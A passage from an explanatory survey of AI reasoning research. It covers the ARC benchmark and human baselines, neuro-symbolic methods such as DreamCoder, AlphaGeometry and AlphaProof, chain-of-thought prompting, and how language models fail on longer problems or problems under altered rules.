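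The 800 public puzzles consist of 400 for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. Another 200 are hidden. The organisers keep 100 of these fully private, for testing programs that run without internet access. They use the other 100, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, whose owners receive the questions during testing.

Chollet tried to restrict the puzzles to knowledge that everyone shares. He relied on Core Knowledge, a theory by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler about what children grasp very early. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with a goal, and that small quantities can differ in number, along with basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. The puzzles require no language or facts. Chollet acknowledged that a system without this core knowledge is still at a disadvantage.

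*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a puzzle in which grey shapes change colour. Here is a smaller puzzle with the same rule. An x is a grey cell, a dot is a black one, and G, R and B are green, red and blue.

```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test
x x . . x    G G . . R     x x x . x    R R R . G     x . . x x
. . . . x    . . . . R     . . . . x    . . . . G     x . . . .
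. x x . x    . B B . R     . . . . .    . . . . .     x x . . x
. x x . .    . B B . .     x x x x .    B B B B .     . . . x x
```

In the first example nothing moves. The horizontal shape turns green, the vertical one red and the square blue, so direction might be what matters. The second example rules that out, because there the vertical shape is green and the horizontal ones are red and blue. What holds in both is the number of cells: two for green, three for red, four for blue. Applying this to the test grid gives:

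```
B . . G G
B . . . .
B B . . R
. . . R R
```

Neither example contains a bent shape, but counting works on bent shapes too. A program that memorised the examples and looked for the closest match would choose Example 1, which differs from the test grid in 10 of its 20 cells. If the program then copied Example 1's colours position by position, it would colour only four of the nine grey cells and get two of those wrong.

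Memorising the rule that four cells means blue doesn't help for long either, because the next puzzle might require moving a shape down by one cell.

### The record to mid-2024

| Solver | Puzzles | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | Public evaluation | 0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of 2024, one attempt | Semi-private | 5% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | Public evaluation | 9% |
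| Best competition entry, 2020 | Private | 20% |
| Best competition entry, end of 2023 | Private | 33% |

The first public competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. According to Chollet and colleagues, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1 per cent. The winning entry used program search, trying sequences of ready-made grid operations until one reproduced the examples. The team that scored 33 per cent in 2023 had started training its model further on each puzzle, so its score can't clearly be credited to program search.

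*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the 2020 winning program had 142 operations, all written by hand. It also quotes the program's creator, who did not feel that the solution "brings us closer to AGI". In Chollet's formula, those operations are priors supplied by the programmer, so the program's lead over GPT-3 doesn't mean that it was more intelligent.

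ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by the organisation that now runs the competitions, credits brute enumeration with a higher score, "up to 50%". This appears to be the 49 per cent of private puzzles that at least one of the 2020 entries solved. No single entry came close to that. Reaching it by combining entries would require knowing which one to trust on each puzzle, and a combination of the two best scored about 31 per cent. The 49 per cent is better evidence about the test than about search. Chollet and colleagues concluded from it that a large fraction of the puzzles were too easily solved by brute force to be informative about AGI.

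### How well people do

The best data on how people do on ARC puzzles come from *H-ARC* (2024). LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five puzzles each, with no time limit on any puzzle.

| Average score | Training puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |

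Individual results varied widely. About a third of the participants given the evaluation puzzles solved everything they tried, and a sixth solved nothing. A quarter dropped out before finishing, so the 64 per cent could be anywhere from 56 to 69, depending on how the dropouts would have done. Some failures were probably due to lack of effort. In a similar study on easier puzzles, Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants for giving nonsensical explanations or failing trivial puzzles.

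It is therefore wrong to put human performance on these puzzles at 100 per cent, as people often do. For ARC-AGI-1, the high figures come from two people who tried the private set, scoring 97 and 98 per cent and together solving every puzzle. Nothing suggests that they were typical. LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 public puzzles were each solved by at least one participant, but this shows whether people can solve the puzzles, not how well an individual performs. The comparable figure for machines is the pooled 49 per cent, not the score of any one program.

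The habit continued with ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, compares a program's score of 72.9 per cent with a "human panel" score of 100 and treats the difference as room for improvement. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the 100 means at least two people solved each puzzle the organisers selected. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates from the published charts that the average tester probably solved 53 per cent or fewer of the puzzles used for the leaderboard scores.

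Even so, the language models of the time did much worse than people. On the same public evaluation puzzles, with one attempt per puzzle, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and the average participant scored 47.8 per cent.

### What a low score proves

Chollet and colleagues attributed the slow progress on ARC to a lack of progress towards AGI. They wrote that generality in the leading systems had been roughly static from 2020 to early 2024, and in their view those systems had only memorised more.

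One result in their own report complicates this. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on the semi-private puzzles when given each puzzle directly in the prompt. With the same weights, it scored 43 per cent when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. Chollet's side can reply that the search supplied the adaptation the model lacked. That may be right, but then the 5 per cent score measures the model under only one way of using it, and does not show that the model lacked the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles.

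A solver may also get a puzzle wrong because it misread the input.

### Do language models just see the grids badly?

People see an ARC grid as coloured shapes, but a language model usually receives it as text, with numbers or colour words listed row by row. In the test grid above, the two cells of the shape at the top right are next to each other in the text, but the vertical arm of the shape on the left is split across three rows.

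Xu and colleagues measured how much this affected GPT-4. They made horizontal and vertical versions of puzzles that were otherwise alike. On one type, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 horizontal puzzles but only 1 of 50 vertical ones, a gap that a general inability to reason would not predict. When they used another program to find the objects and gave GPT-4 a list of them, it solved 48 of the horizontal puzzles and 49 of the vertical ones.

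They did the same with real ARC puzzles. On 50 of the easiest, the object lists raised the number GPT-4 solved from 13 to 23. On all 400 training puzzles, the number rose only from 81 to 97, so most of the failures remained. It is hard to say exactly how many of the failures were due to perception. The program that made the lists had already solved the 50 easy puzzles, and it divided up each grid in whatever way best suited its own solution, so the lists may have contained part of the answer. On the harder puzzles, it may have picked out the wrong objects.

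ConceptARC, the set of easier puzzles by Moskvichev and colleagues, tests whether a solver understands a concept or has only solved one puzzle that uses it. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles for each and three test grids per puzzle. A trick may solve one counting puzzle, but it is unlikely to solve all ten. Average human scores ranged from 83 to 97 per cent across the concepts, compared with 3 to 33 per cent for GPT-4 and 23 to 77 per cent for the 2020 Kaggle winner.

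The text format may have been an obstacle for GPT-4 even though the Kaggle winner worked from the same sort of text. The winner's hand-written operations included one for splitting a grid into objects, which GPT-4 had to do without such help.

Models did worse when they were shown the puzzles as images instead of text. Xu and colleagues gave images of the 50 easy puzzles to the version of GPT-4 that accepts them, and it solved 2. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) likewise found that models score lower on images than on text, partly because they confuse neighbouring cells in a large grid. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models describe each image in words before looking for a rule, which improved their results considerably. They traced about 80 per cent of failures to perception. However, they used three other sets of visual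 puzzles, not ARC-AGI-1, and their finding concerns models that work from images, so it cannot explain the low scores of models that worked from text.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) later separated visual perception from reasoning more clearly. It tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on ConceptARC without letting it run code. The model solved 77 per cent of the puzzles from text and 6 per cent from images. People, working from images with one attempt, solved 73 per cent. Presenting the puzzles as rows of numbers was evidently not a permanent barrier, since a better model could solve most of them in that form.

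Beger and colleagues also had the models write down the rule they were using. When o3 was given the puzzles as text and allowed to use code, about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The figure for people is rough because about a fifth of their rules could not be classified. In a puzzle where the solver should remove the top and bottom shapes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it produced a wrong answer on the test grid. With images, by contrast, the models found the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid.

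The claim that text models fail only because they misread the grids is therefore partly true of GPT-4. Misreading explains almost all of its failures on the vertical puzzles and an unknown share of the rest.

### Can a score measure efficiency?

Chollet's formula for intelligence includes skill, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty, but an ARC score measures only skill. The test was meant to hold the other three roughly constant by giving a few examples per puzzle, relying on priors that everyone has, and using puzzles nobody has seen.

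Developers can get around each of these by building operations into their programs, as the 2020 winner did, or by generating more practice material. By the end of 2024, one collection had 400,000 extra puzzles in the style of ARC. Entrants can also learn a little about the hidden puzzles by seeing which changes improve their scores. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the competitions had reported some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles.

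More computing power can also raise a score. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would reach 85 per cent if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. They concluded that a score can now be given only to a method together with its budget. ARC Prize began requiring cost to be reported with the score in December 2024, after o3 gained 12 points by using 172 times as much computing. The rule is sensible, but dollars per puzzle do not measure efficiency as the formula defines it, because the formula counts information and leaves out computation.

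Nobody can calculate the formula's quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find it. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty among ARC's weaknesses. A developer could train on all 800 public puzzles, but nobody had measured how much the hidden puzzles differed from them.

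## 2018 to 2026: combining neural networks with programs and logic

The networks that Lake and Baroni tested in 2017 did not apply rules consistently. An ordinary computer program that contains a rule, such as the one for "twice", applies it to every verb, including verbs added years later. But few programs can work out a rule from a photograph or a handful of examples, whereas a trained network can often make a good guess. Neuro-symbolic methods try to combine these advantages. Usually a network suggests a rule or a next step, and an explicit program or a system of logic applies or checks it exactly.

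### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that reproduces given examples. To keep the search manageable, researchers usually define a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations for one kind of task. A DSL for grid puzzles might include operations that rotate the grid, keep only the largest shape, or fill any holes.

Suppose the hidden rule is to keep the largest shape, paint it red, crop the grid and mirror it left to right. The solution takes four operations. If there are ten operations to choose from at each step, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 programs of that length. A computer can quickly run them all on the example inputs and discard those that give the wrong outputs. But there are 100 million programs of length eight. With the 142 operations of the program that won the 2020 Kaggle contest, there are more than 400 million programs of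 length four.

A network can shorten the search by using the examples to predict which operations are likely. If every output is red, "paint every shape red" is a likely operation. If the network gives the right operation a probability of 0.4 at each of the four positions, the whole program has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 39 programs can be at least that likely, and a search that starts with the most likely program finds the solution within 39 attempts. Poor predictions can make the search slower than a blind one, but the computer still tests every candidate against the examples.

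The Kaggle winner, a program by a competitor named Wind, had no neural network to guide it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, list its score on the public evaluation puzzles as 39 per cent, about twice its score on the private ones. They don't consider the public score a fair comparison, because Wind looked at those puzzles while designing the program. That may not explain the whole drop. A small version of their own system, trained on material derived from other puzzles, also fell from 36.5 to 19 per cent, so the private puzzles are probably harder.

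### Rules learned by gradient descent

Inductive logic programming looks for logical rules instead of sequences of operations. It starts with some background facts, a list of statements that should follow from them, and a list of statements that should not. To learn what an even number is, a system might get the fact that 0 is zero, the facts that 1 comes after 0, 2 after 1 and so on, and the numbers up to 10 sorted into even and not even. One solution is:

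```
even(X)        if  zero(X)
even(X)        if  even(Y) and plus_two(Y, X)
plus_two(X, Y) if  next(X, Z) and next(Z, Y)
```

Nobody supplies the relation `plus_two`, so the system has to invent it.

Traditional rule-learning systems turn each candidate rule on or off until they find a combination that fits every example. If 7 is mislabeled as even, the correct rules no longer fit every example. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaced these on-off choices with weights that gradient descent can adjust gradually.

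Their system first generates every rule that fits a template, which sets limits such as how many relations the system may invent. It gives each candidate definition a weight and converts the weights into probabilities. Then it applies all the candidates to the known facts, averages their conclusions weighted by those probabilities, and repeats this for a set number of steps. If candidates with a total probability of 0.3 imply that 4 is even, that statement gets a truth value of about 0.3. The correct value is 1, so training raises the weights of those candidates. Unless training gets stuck, nearly all the probability ends up on one set of rules that a person can read.

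A wrong label now shifts the weights in the wrong direction but doesn't rule out the right answer. The system still performed reasonably with up to 20 per cent of its training examples mislabelled. From examples of which numbers from 0 to 6 are divisible by three, it also learned rules that work for numbers of any size. The programmer Joel Grus had trained an ordinary network on a similar task with the numbers from 100 to 1,024, and it failed on the numbers below 100 in every run.

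Evans and Grefenstette call their system "doomed to generalise". Its rules can contain variables but no particular numbers, so it cannot memorise that 6 is a correct answer. Marcus found this kind of extrapolation missing in networks, but the system gets it by using a language that cannot express exceptions.

The method needs so much memory that they tested it only on small problems, with relations between at most two things. When learning divisibility by five, it found the right rules from only 30 per cent of random starting points. They also acknowledged that a template can easily contain hidden knowledge of the solution. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replaced the templates with attention-based operators and wrote that existing methods still scaled poorly to noisy data.

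### A language that grows

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that adds routines to its own DSL. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, and a network decides which programs to try first.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments that recur, and turns the most useful ones into new operations. A fragment is useful if adding it makes the language and the solutions shorter in total.
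3. In the dreaming phase, it writes random programs in the enlarged language and uses them to make up practice problems. It solves these and trains the network to predict the solutions, along with those it found while awake.

The difficulty of a search is roughly the number of likely choices at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. New routines reduce the number of steps, and the network reduces the number of choices worth trying. In the grid language, for example, "keep the largest shape and paint it red" could become a single operation. There would then be 11 operations instead of 10, but the solution would need three steps instead of four, so the number of possible programs would fall from 10,000 to 1,331.

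Reusing learned routines greatly shortened DreamCoder's search for a program that sorts lists of numbers. It first made a routine that picks out the items passing a test, used that to build one that finds the largest number in a list, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. With these routines, it found a five-call sorting program in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

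They also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition. A typical problem is to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and do the same for other names. DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of the problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with ten minutes for each. With the competition's larger computing budget, it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best entrant, which had a hand-made set of operations for each problem. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and a few general list operations, and learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples.

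However, every new routine is a combination of old ones. The original language could already express the 32-call sorting program, and DreamCoder only made it easier for the search to find. If the original language cannot express a solution, more cycles will not change that. DreamCoder also needed practice in each field, typically 100 to 200 tasks, so its routines for editing text would be little help in building a tower of blocks.

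### Networks that propose, systems that check

In geometry, the difficult step is often to draw something that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One way is to mark the midpoint D of BC and join it to A. The two smaller triangles then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. A deduction program can make these deductions easily once D is marked, but it could add infinitely many points and needs some way to choose D.

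AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine first deduces everything it can from the given facts. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model proposes one new point or line and the engine tries again. They alternate until they find a proof or run out of attempts.

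The model learned without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric conditions and ran the engine on them. They traced each conclusion back to the conditions it depended on, which gave 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of these proofs used points that did not appear in the theorem, and the model learned from those proofs which points are worth adding.

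They tested several methods on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve slightly more than 25 problems. The engine was responsible for over half of AlphaGeometry's result, and adding GPT-4's suggestions barely improved on what the engine achieved, so the specialised training mattered a lot. The human-written rules had comparable computing time. On a broader set of 231 problems, the rules solved 92.2 per cent and AlphaGeometry 98.7, so the network's advantage was mainly on the hardest problems. All these problems were written in a narrow geometric language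 that could express only three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems, even excluding combinatorial ones.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language that can express far more of mathematics and in which a computer checks every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the system in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full account in *Nature* as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Given the current state of a proof, a neural network suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries these steps in Lean and continues with the most promising.

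Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Most of its ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even a mistranslated problem was usable, because it was still a definite statement that was either provable or not. AlphaProof lost a point for each step of a proof, which rewarded short proofs.

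For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying again. On two test sets, this raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over a long search, but used up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. This is a clear case of adaptation, since the network's weights change after it is given the problem.

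At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four out of six, equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took days. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers reported limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

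Checking each step stops errors from compounding in long reasoning. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, a solver that gets 99 per cent of its steps right can retry the failures and complete a hundred steps in about 101 attempts. Lean verifies only that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof, so AlphaProof still has to search for useful steps.

### What a fixed language leaves out

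No program built from the ten grid operations can solve the ARC-style puzzle in which a shape's colour depends on its number of cells, because none of the operations counts cells. This is an example of Kim and Kim's main objection to program synthesis, which is that the DSL a researcher starts with limits both what the system can generalise to and how it can adapt. They wanted languages that could change.

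One reply is to drop the special language and have a language model write ordinary code. In Python the rule takes two lines, given functions that find and paint shapes:

```
for shape in find_shapes(grid):
    paint(shape, {2: green, 3: red, 4: blue}[len(shape)])
```

Python can express any rule that a computer can carry out, so Kim and Kim's objection no longer holds in principle. But the space of Python programs is far too large to search without guidance, so the language model's guesses have to narrow the search, as the DSL used to. In practice, the search still won't find a program that the model is very unlikely to write.

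Greenblatt had tried this a few months before Kim and Kim's paper, in the experiment that raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private ARC puzzles to 43 per cent. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes a larger run on 100 of the public evaluation puzzles. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o where their outputs were wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that fitted all the examples.

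This method solved 50 per cent of the puzzles with three attempts each and 48 per cent with two. Without the repairs it solved 37 per cent. Doubling the number of programs added only about three percentage points each time, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70 per cent would take about two million programs per puzzle. He had already used over a thousand times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants.

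Greenblatt argued that the result contradicts Chollet's view that language models do not learn anything while in use. Thousands of random Python programs would solve essentially nothing, but a few thousand written by GPT-4o often included a correct one. Reading the examples must therefore have moved the model's guesses close to the solution, which he considers a weak form of learning.

Greenblatt wrote worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for the prompts and devised better text descriptions of the grids. At 1,024 programs per puzzle, improvements of this sort raised the score from 25 to 30 per cent, so a sceptic could say that he did much of the adapting himself. But he used the same few prompts for all the puzzles, so they could not have contained each puzzle's rule. The public puzzles might have been in GPT-4o's training data, but that is unlikely to explain much, because the 43 per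 cent score was on puzzles that were not public, and ARC Prize reports that it took only 2,048 programs per puzzle.

### Writing a program or drawing the answer

A model can also skip the program and predict the output grid directly. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches while keeping nearly everything else the same. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solves an ARC training puzzle and can generate new inputs for it, and used language models to recombine the programs into many thousands of new puzzles. They then trained two copies of the same small language model, one to write the program behind a puzzle and the other to predict the output grid.

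The model that wrote programs and the model that predicted answers directly solved mostly different puzzles. Chance differences in training did not seem to explain the split, because models of the same type solved similar puzzles even when trained from different random starting weights. Programs worked better for counting and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

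For a larger version, the researchers wrote 60 more programs and expanded the training set to 400,000 puzzles. In the combined system, the first model writes programs, and the second predicts the answer if no program fits the examples.

| Method | Public evaluation puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Writing up to 20,000 programs per puzzle | 38% |
| Predicting the grid | 29% |
| Predicting the grid, with test-time training and comparison of several versions of the puzzle | 43% |
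| Both methods combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Fitting the examples is weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof. About 9 per cent of the programs that reproduced every example gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The method also depends on generating many programs. When Li and colleagues cut the number to a few hundred per puzzle, it solved 4 per cent of the private puzzles, compared with 18 per cent for direct prediction. Chollet and colleagues reported that all the top ARC entries of 2024 combined the two methods, and that the best entries using only one scored around 40 per cent.

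Li and colleagues compare their two models to human intuition and deliberation. They tentatively suggest that the division may come from the problems rather than the solver, since both models had the same design and were trained on the same puzzles. The comparison is limited because people move back and forth between intuition and deliberation, whereas the combined system tries one method and then the other.

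Their system also does not improve by solving new puzzles. SOAR, which won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, does improve this way, by training a language model on the results of its own program searches. It reached up to 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made DSL or a collection of solutions. Li and colleagues thought code would also suit precise models of how a world works, and researchers later applied this idea to unfamiliar games.

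### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which general methods that use more computing power then outperform. The built-in knowledge helps at first but later limits the program. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

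Much of the evidence on neuro-symbolic methods supports his view. AlphaGeometry's network was better at adding points than the human-written rules. Li and colleagues gained little from writing more programs by hand, but their scores kept improving as they used more computing power on generated puzzles. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced Python with English in a search of this kind. The language model Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle, and if none worked perfectly, it revised the best ones. English instructions can describe a rule that is awkward to code, but a model has to carry them out, so they lose the exactness of a program.

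Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough. Greenblatt expected ARC to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale". His experiment fits both positions, because a larger language model wrote candidate programs and a Python interpreter ran them. Sutton counted search among the general methods he favoured. His argument is much stronger against hand-made grid operations than against an interpreter or a proof checker, which contains no advice on how to solve a particular problem. Some researchers still use hand-made operations. For example, the solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) has its own domain-specific language.

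*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, which goes furthest against the trend by using no neural network. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them, and favours those that describe a puzzle's grids most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at $0.000035 each. This score is far below the 72.9 per cent achieved by the program Land described the same year, but surprisingly high for so little computing.

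Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural solver that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the contest's top score as 24 per cent. The gain of seven or eight points is only approximate because the two scores may come from different puzzles. Case and Danger do not recommend giving up neural networks, and they used Anthropic's Claude models for help with the code.

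## 2022 to 2024: language models that failed on longer or altered problems

AlphaProof relies on Lean to check its steps, and Greenblatt's search relied on Python to carry out its steps. A language model can also solve some multi-step problems without such tools if it writes out the steps before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model replied that 27 were left when its examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

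The method more than doubled the scores of the largest models on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems. It either helped very little or lowered scores on problems with a single step.

Writing out the steps works because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or piece of a word it produces. If it has to answer at once, the whole calculation must fit into those layers, whether the problem has two steps or twenty. Each step it writes gives it more passes, and later passes can read the results of earlier ones, so the text serves as memory, like the paper in long multiplication.

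Extra passes alone were not enough. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the working, the scores stayed about the same as without it. Working that came after the answer didn't help either. (This may have changed since. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler text improved the arithmetic of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.)

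Chain-of-thought prompting raised hopes of System 2 reasoning because it seemed to work in any large enough model. Wei and colleagues thought it could in principle apply to any task that people can solve through language. But when they read 50 of one model's wrong solutions, the reasoning in 46 per cent was almost right, apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings.

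### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a hundred steps in a row right about 37 per cent of the time, so small error rates matter more as problems get longer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used a more general version of this calculation to argue that language models might be inherently limited on long problems.

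Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right, and *c* the chance that a step gets back to the right result after an earlier error. The chance of being right after *n* steps is then:

sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

If *c* is zero, this gives the 37 per cent. Otherwise the chance of success levels off at *c*/(*c* + ε) as the problem gets longer. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* is much smaller than ε, because they were thinking of a second mistake that cancels the first by chance. A solver that rereads its work can do far better. If ε is 0.01 and the solver has a 9 per cent chance of repairing an existing error at each step (*c* = 0.09), it ends up right at least 90 per cent of the time, however long the problem is.

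Assuming that errors are independent can also lead to underestimating how many long problems a model will solve. Suppose a model makes errors on 10 per cent of the steps in one problem out of ten, and none in the other nine. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step, but it solves about 90 per cent of hundred-step problems.

The calculation therefore applies to a solver that rarely corrects itself. Dziri and colleagues thought the models of 2023 fit this description because they write one word at a time and commit to each. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, often go back over their own work.

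### Longer problems

Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication and on logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out which person, pet and so on belongs to each house. In both, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

To test whether the models had failed for lack of training, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and, separately, on 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions gave the same result. For multiplication, they continued training long after the scores had stopped improving, at a cost of $90,000, and the model still could not handle larger numbers.

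This is better evidence than GPT-4's decline that a model lacks a general method. A solver with a general method should lose only a little accuracy on slightly longer numbers, even if it makes occasional mistakes.

Later models do better, but they still fail when the numbers are long enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported that by 2026 most models got more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, but that even the leading models could not do five-digit ones this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50 per cent up to eight digits and that all of them failed at 15.

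A small error rate on each single-digit product could produce much of that fall, because the number of products rises from 64 to 225. A model that solves half of the eight-digit problems will, at the same error rate per product, solve about 9 per cent of the 15-digit ones.

Language models also struggle with addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two long numbers, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. A model that can use a calculator has little practical need to multiply 15-digit numbers itself, but using one doesn't show whether the network can follow a long procedure reliably. *The Illusion of Thinking* reopened that question in 2025 with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

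### Familiar tasks under new rules

Someone who understands addition can also add in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, they add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so they write 3 and carry 1, which gives 63. The procedure is the same one people learn at school, but the familiar base-10 answer, 62, is wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this idea. These are some of GPT-4's results when they asked it to think step by step:

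| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% | 38.6% (base 9) |
| Working out what a program does | 73.5% | 24.8% (lists count from 1, not 0) |
| Placing objects by compass direction | 98% | 9% (directions turned by 180 degrees) |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% | 82.7% (premises contradict common sense) |

Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had understood the instructions by asking it easier questions that depended on the same change, such as which number comes next in base 9. It got 90 per cent of those right, so confusion about the rules explains only part of the drop. It also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. One would expect this if its skill depended partly on how often it had seen such sums.

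However, examples closed most of the gap. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included 16 worked sums, with no change to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues stress that the gain was levelling off and that a gap remained. The model could evidently do most of these sums, but had failed to do them when given only a description of the rule. In Chollet's terms, it needed more experience than a person might.

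Wu and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the difference is unknown. They argue that people might be slower under unfamiliar rules but would succeed with enough time, and they acknowledge that their set-up may not have given the models a comparable chance. The argument is plausible for base-9 arithmetic, but guesses about human scores on the ARC puzzles turned out to be far too high.

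In 2023, GPT-4 lost less accuracy than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, when sums were changed from base 10 to base 9. The two models were about equally good in base 10, but GPT-3.5 got only 9.8 per cent of the base-9 sums right. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reused arithmetic in other bases as one of its tests. It is unclear how much accuracy the leading models of 2026 lose in other bases.

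### School problems with changed details

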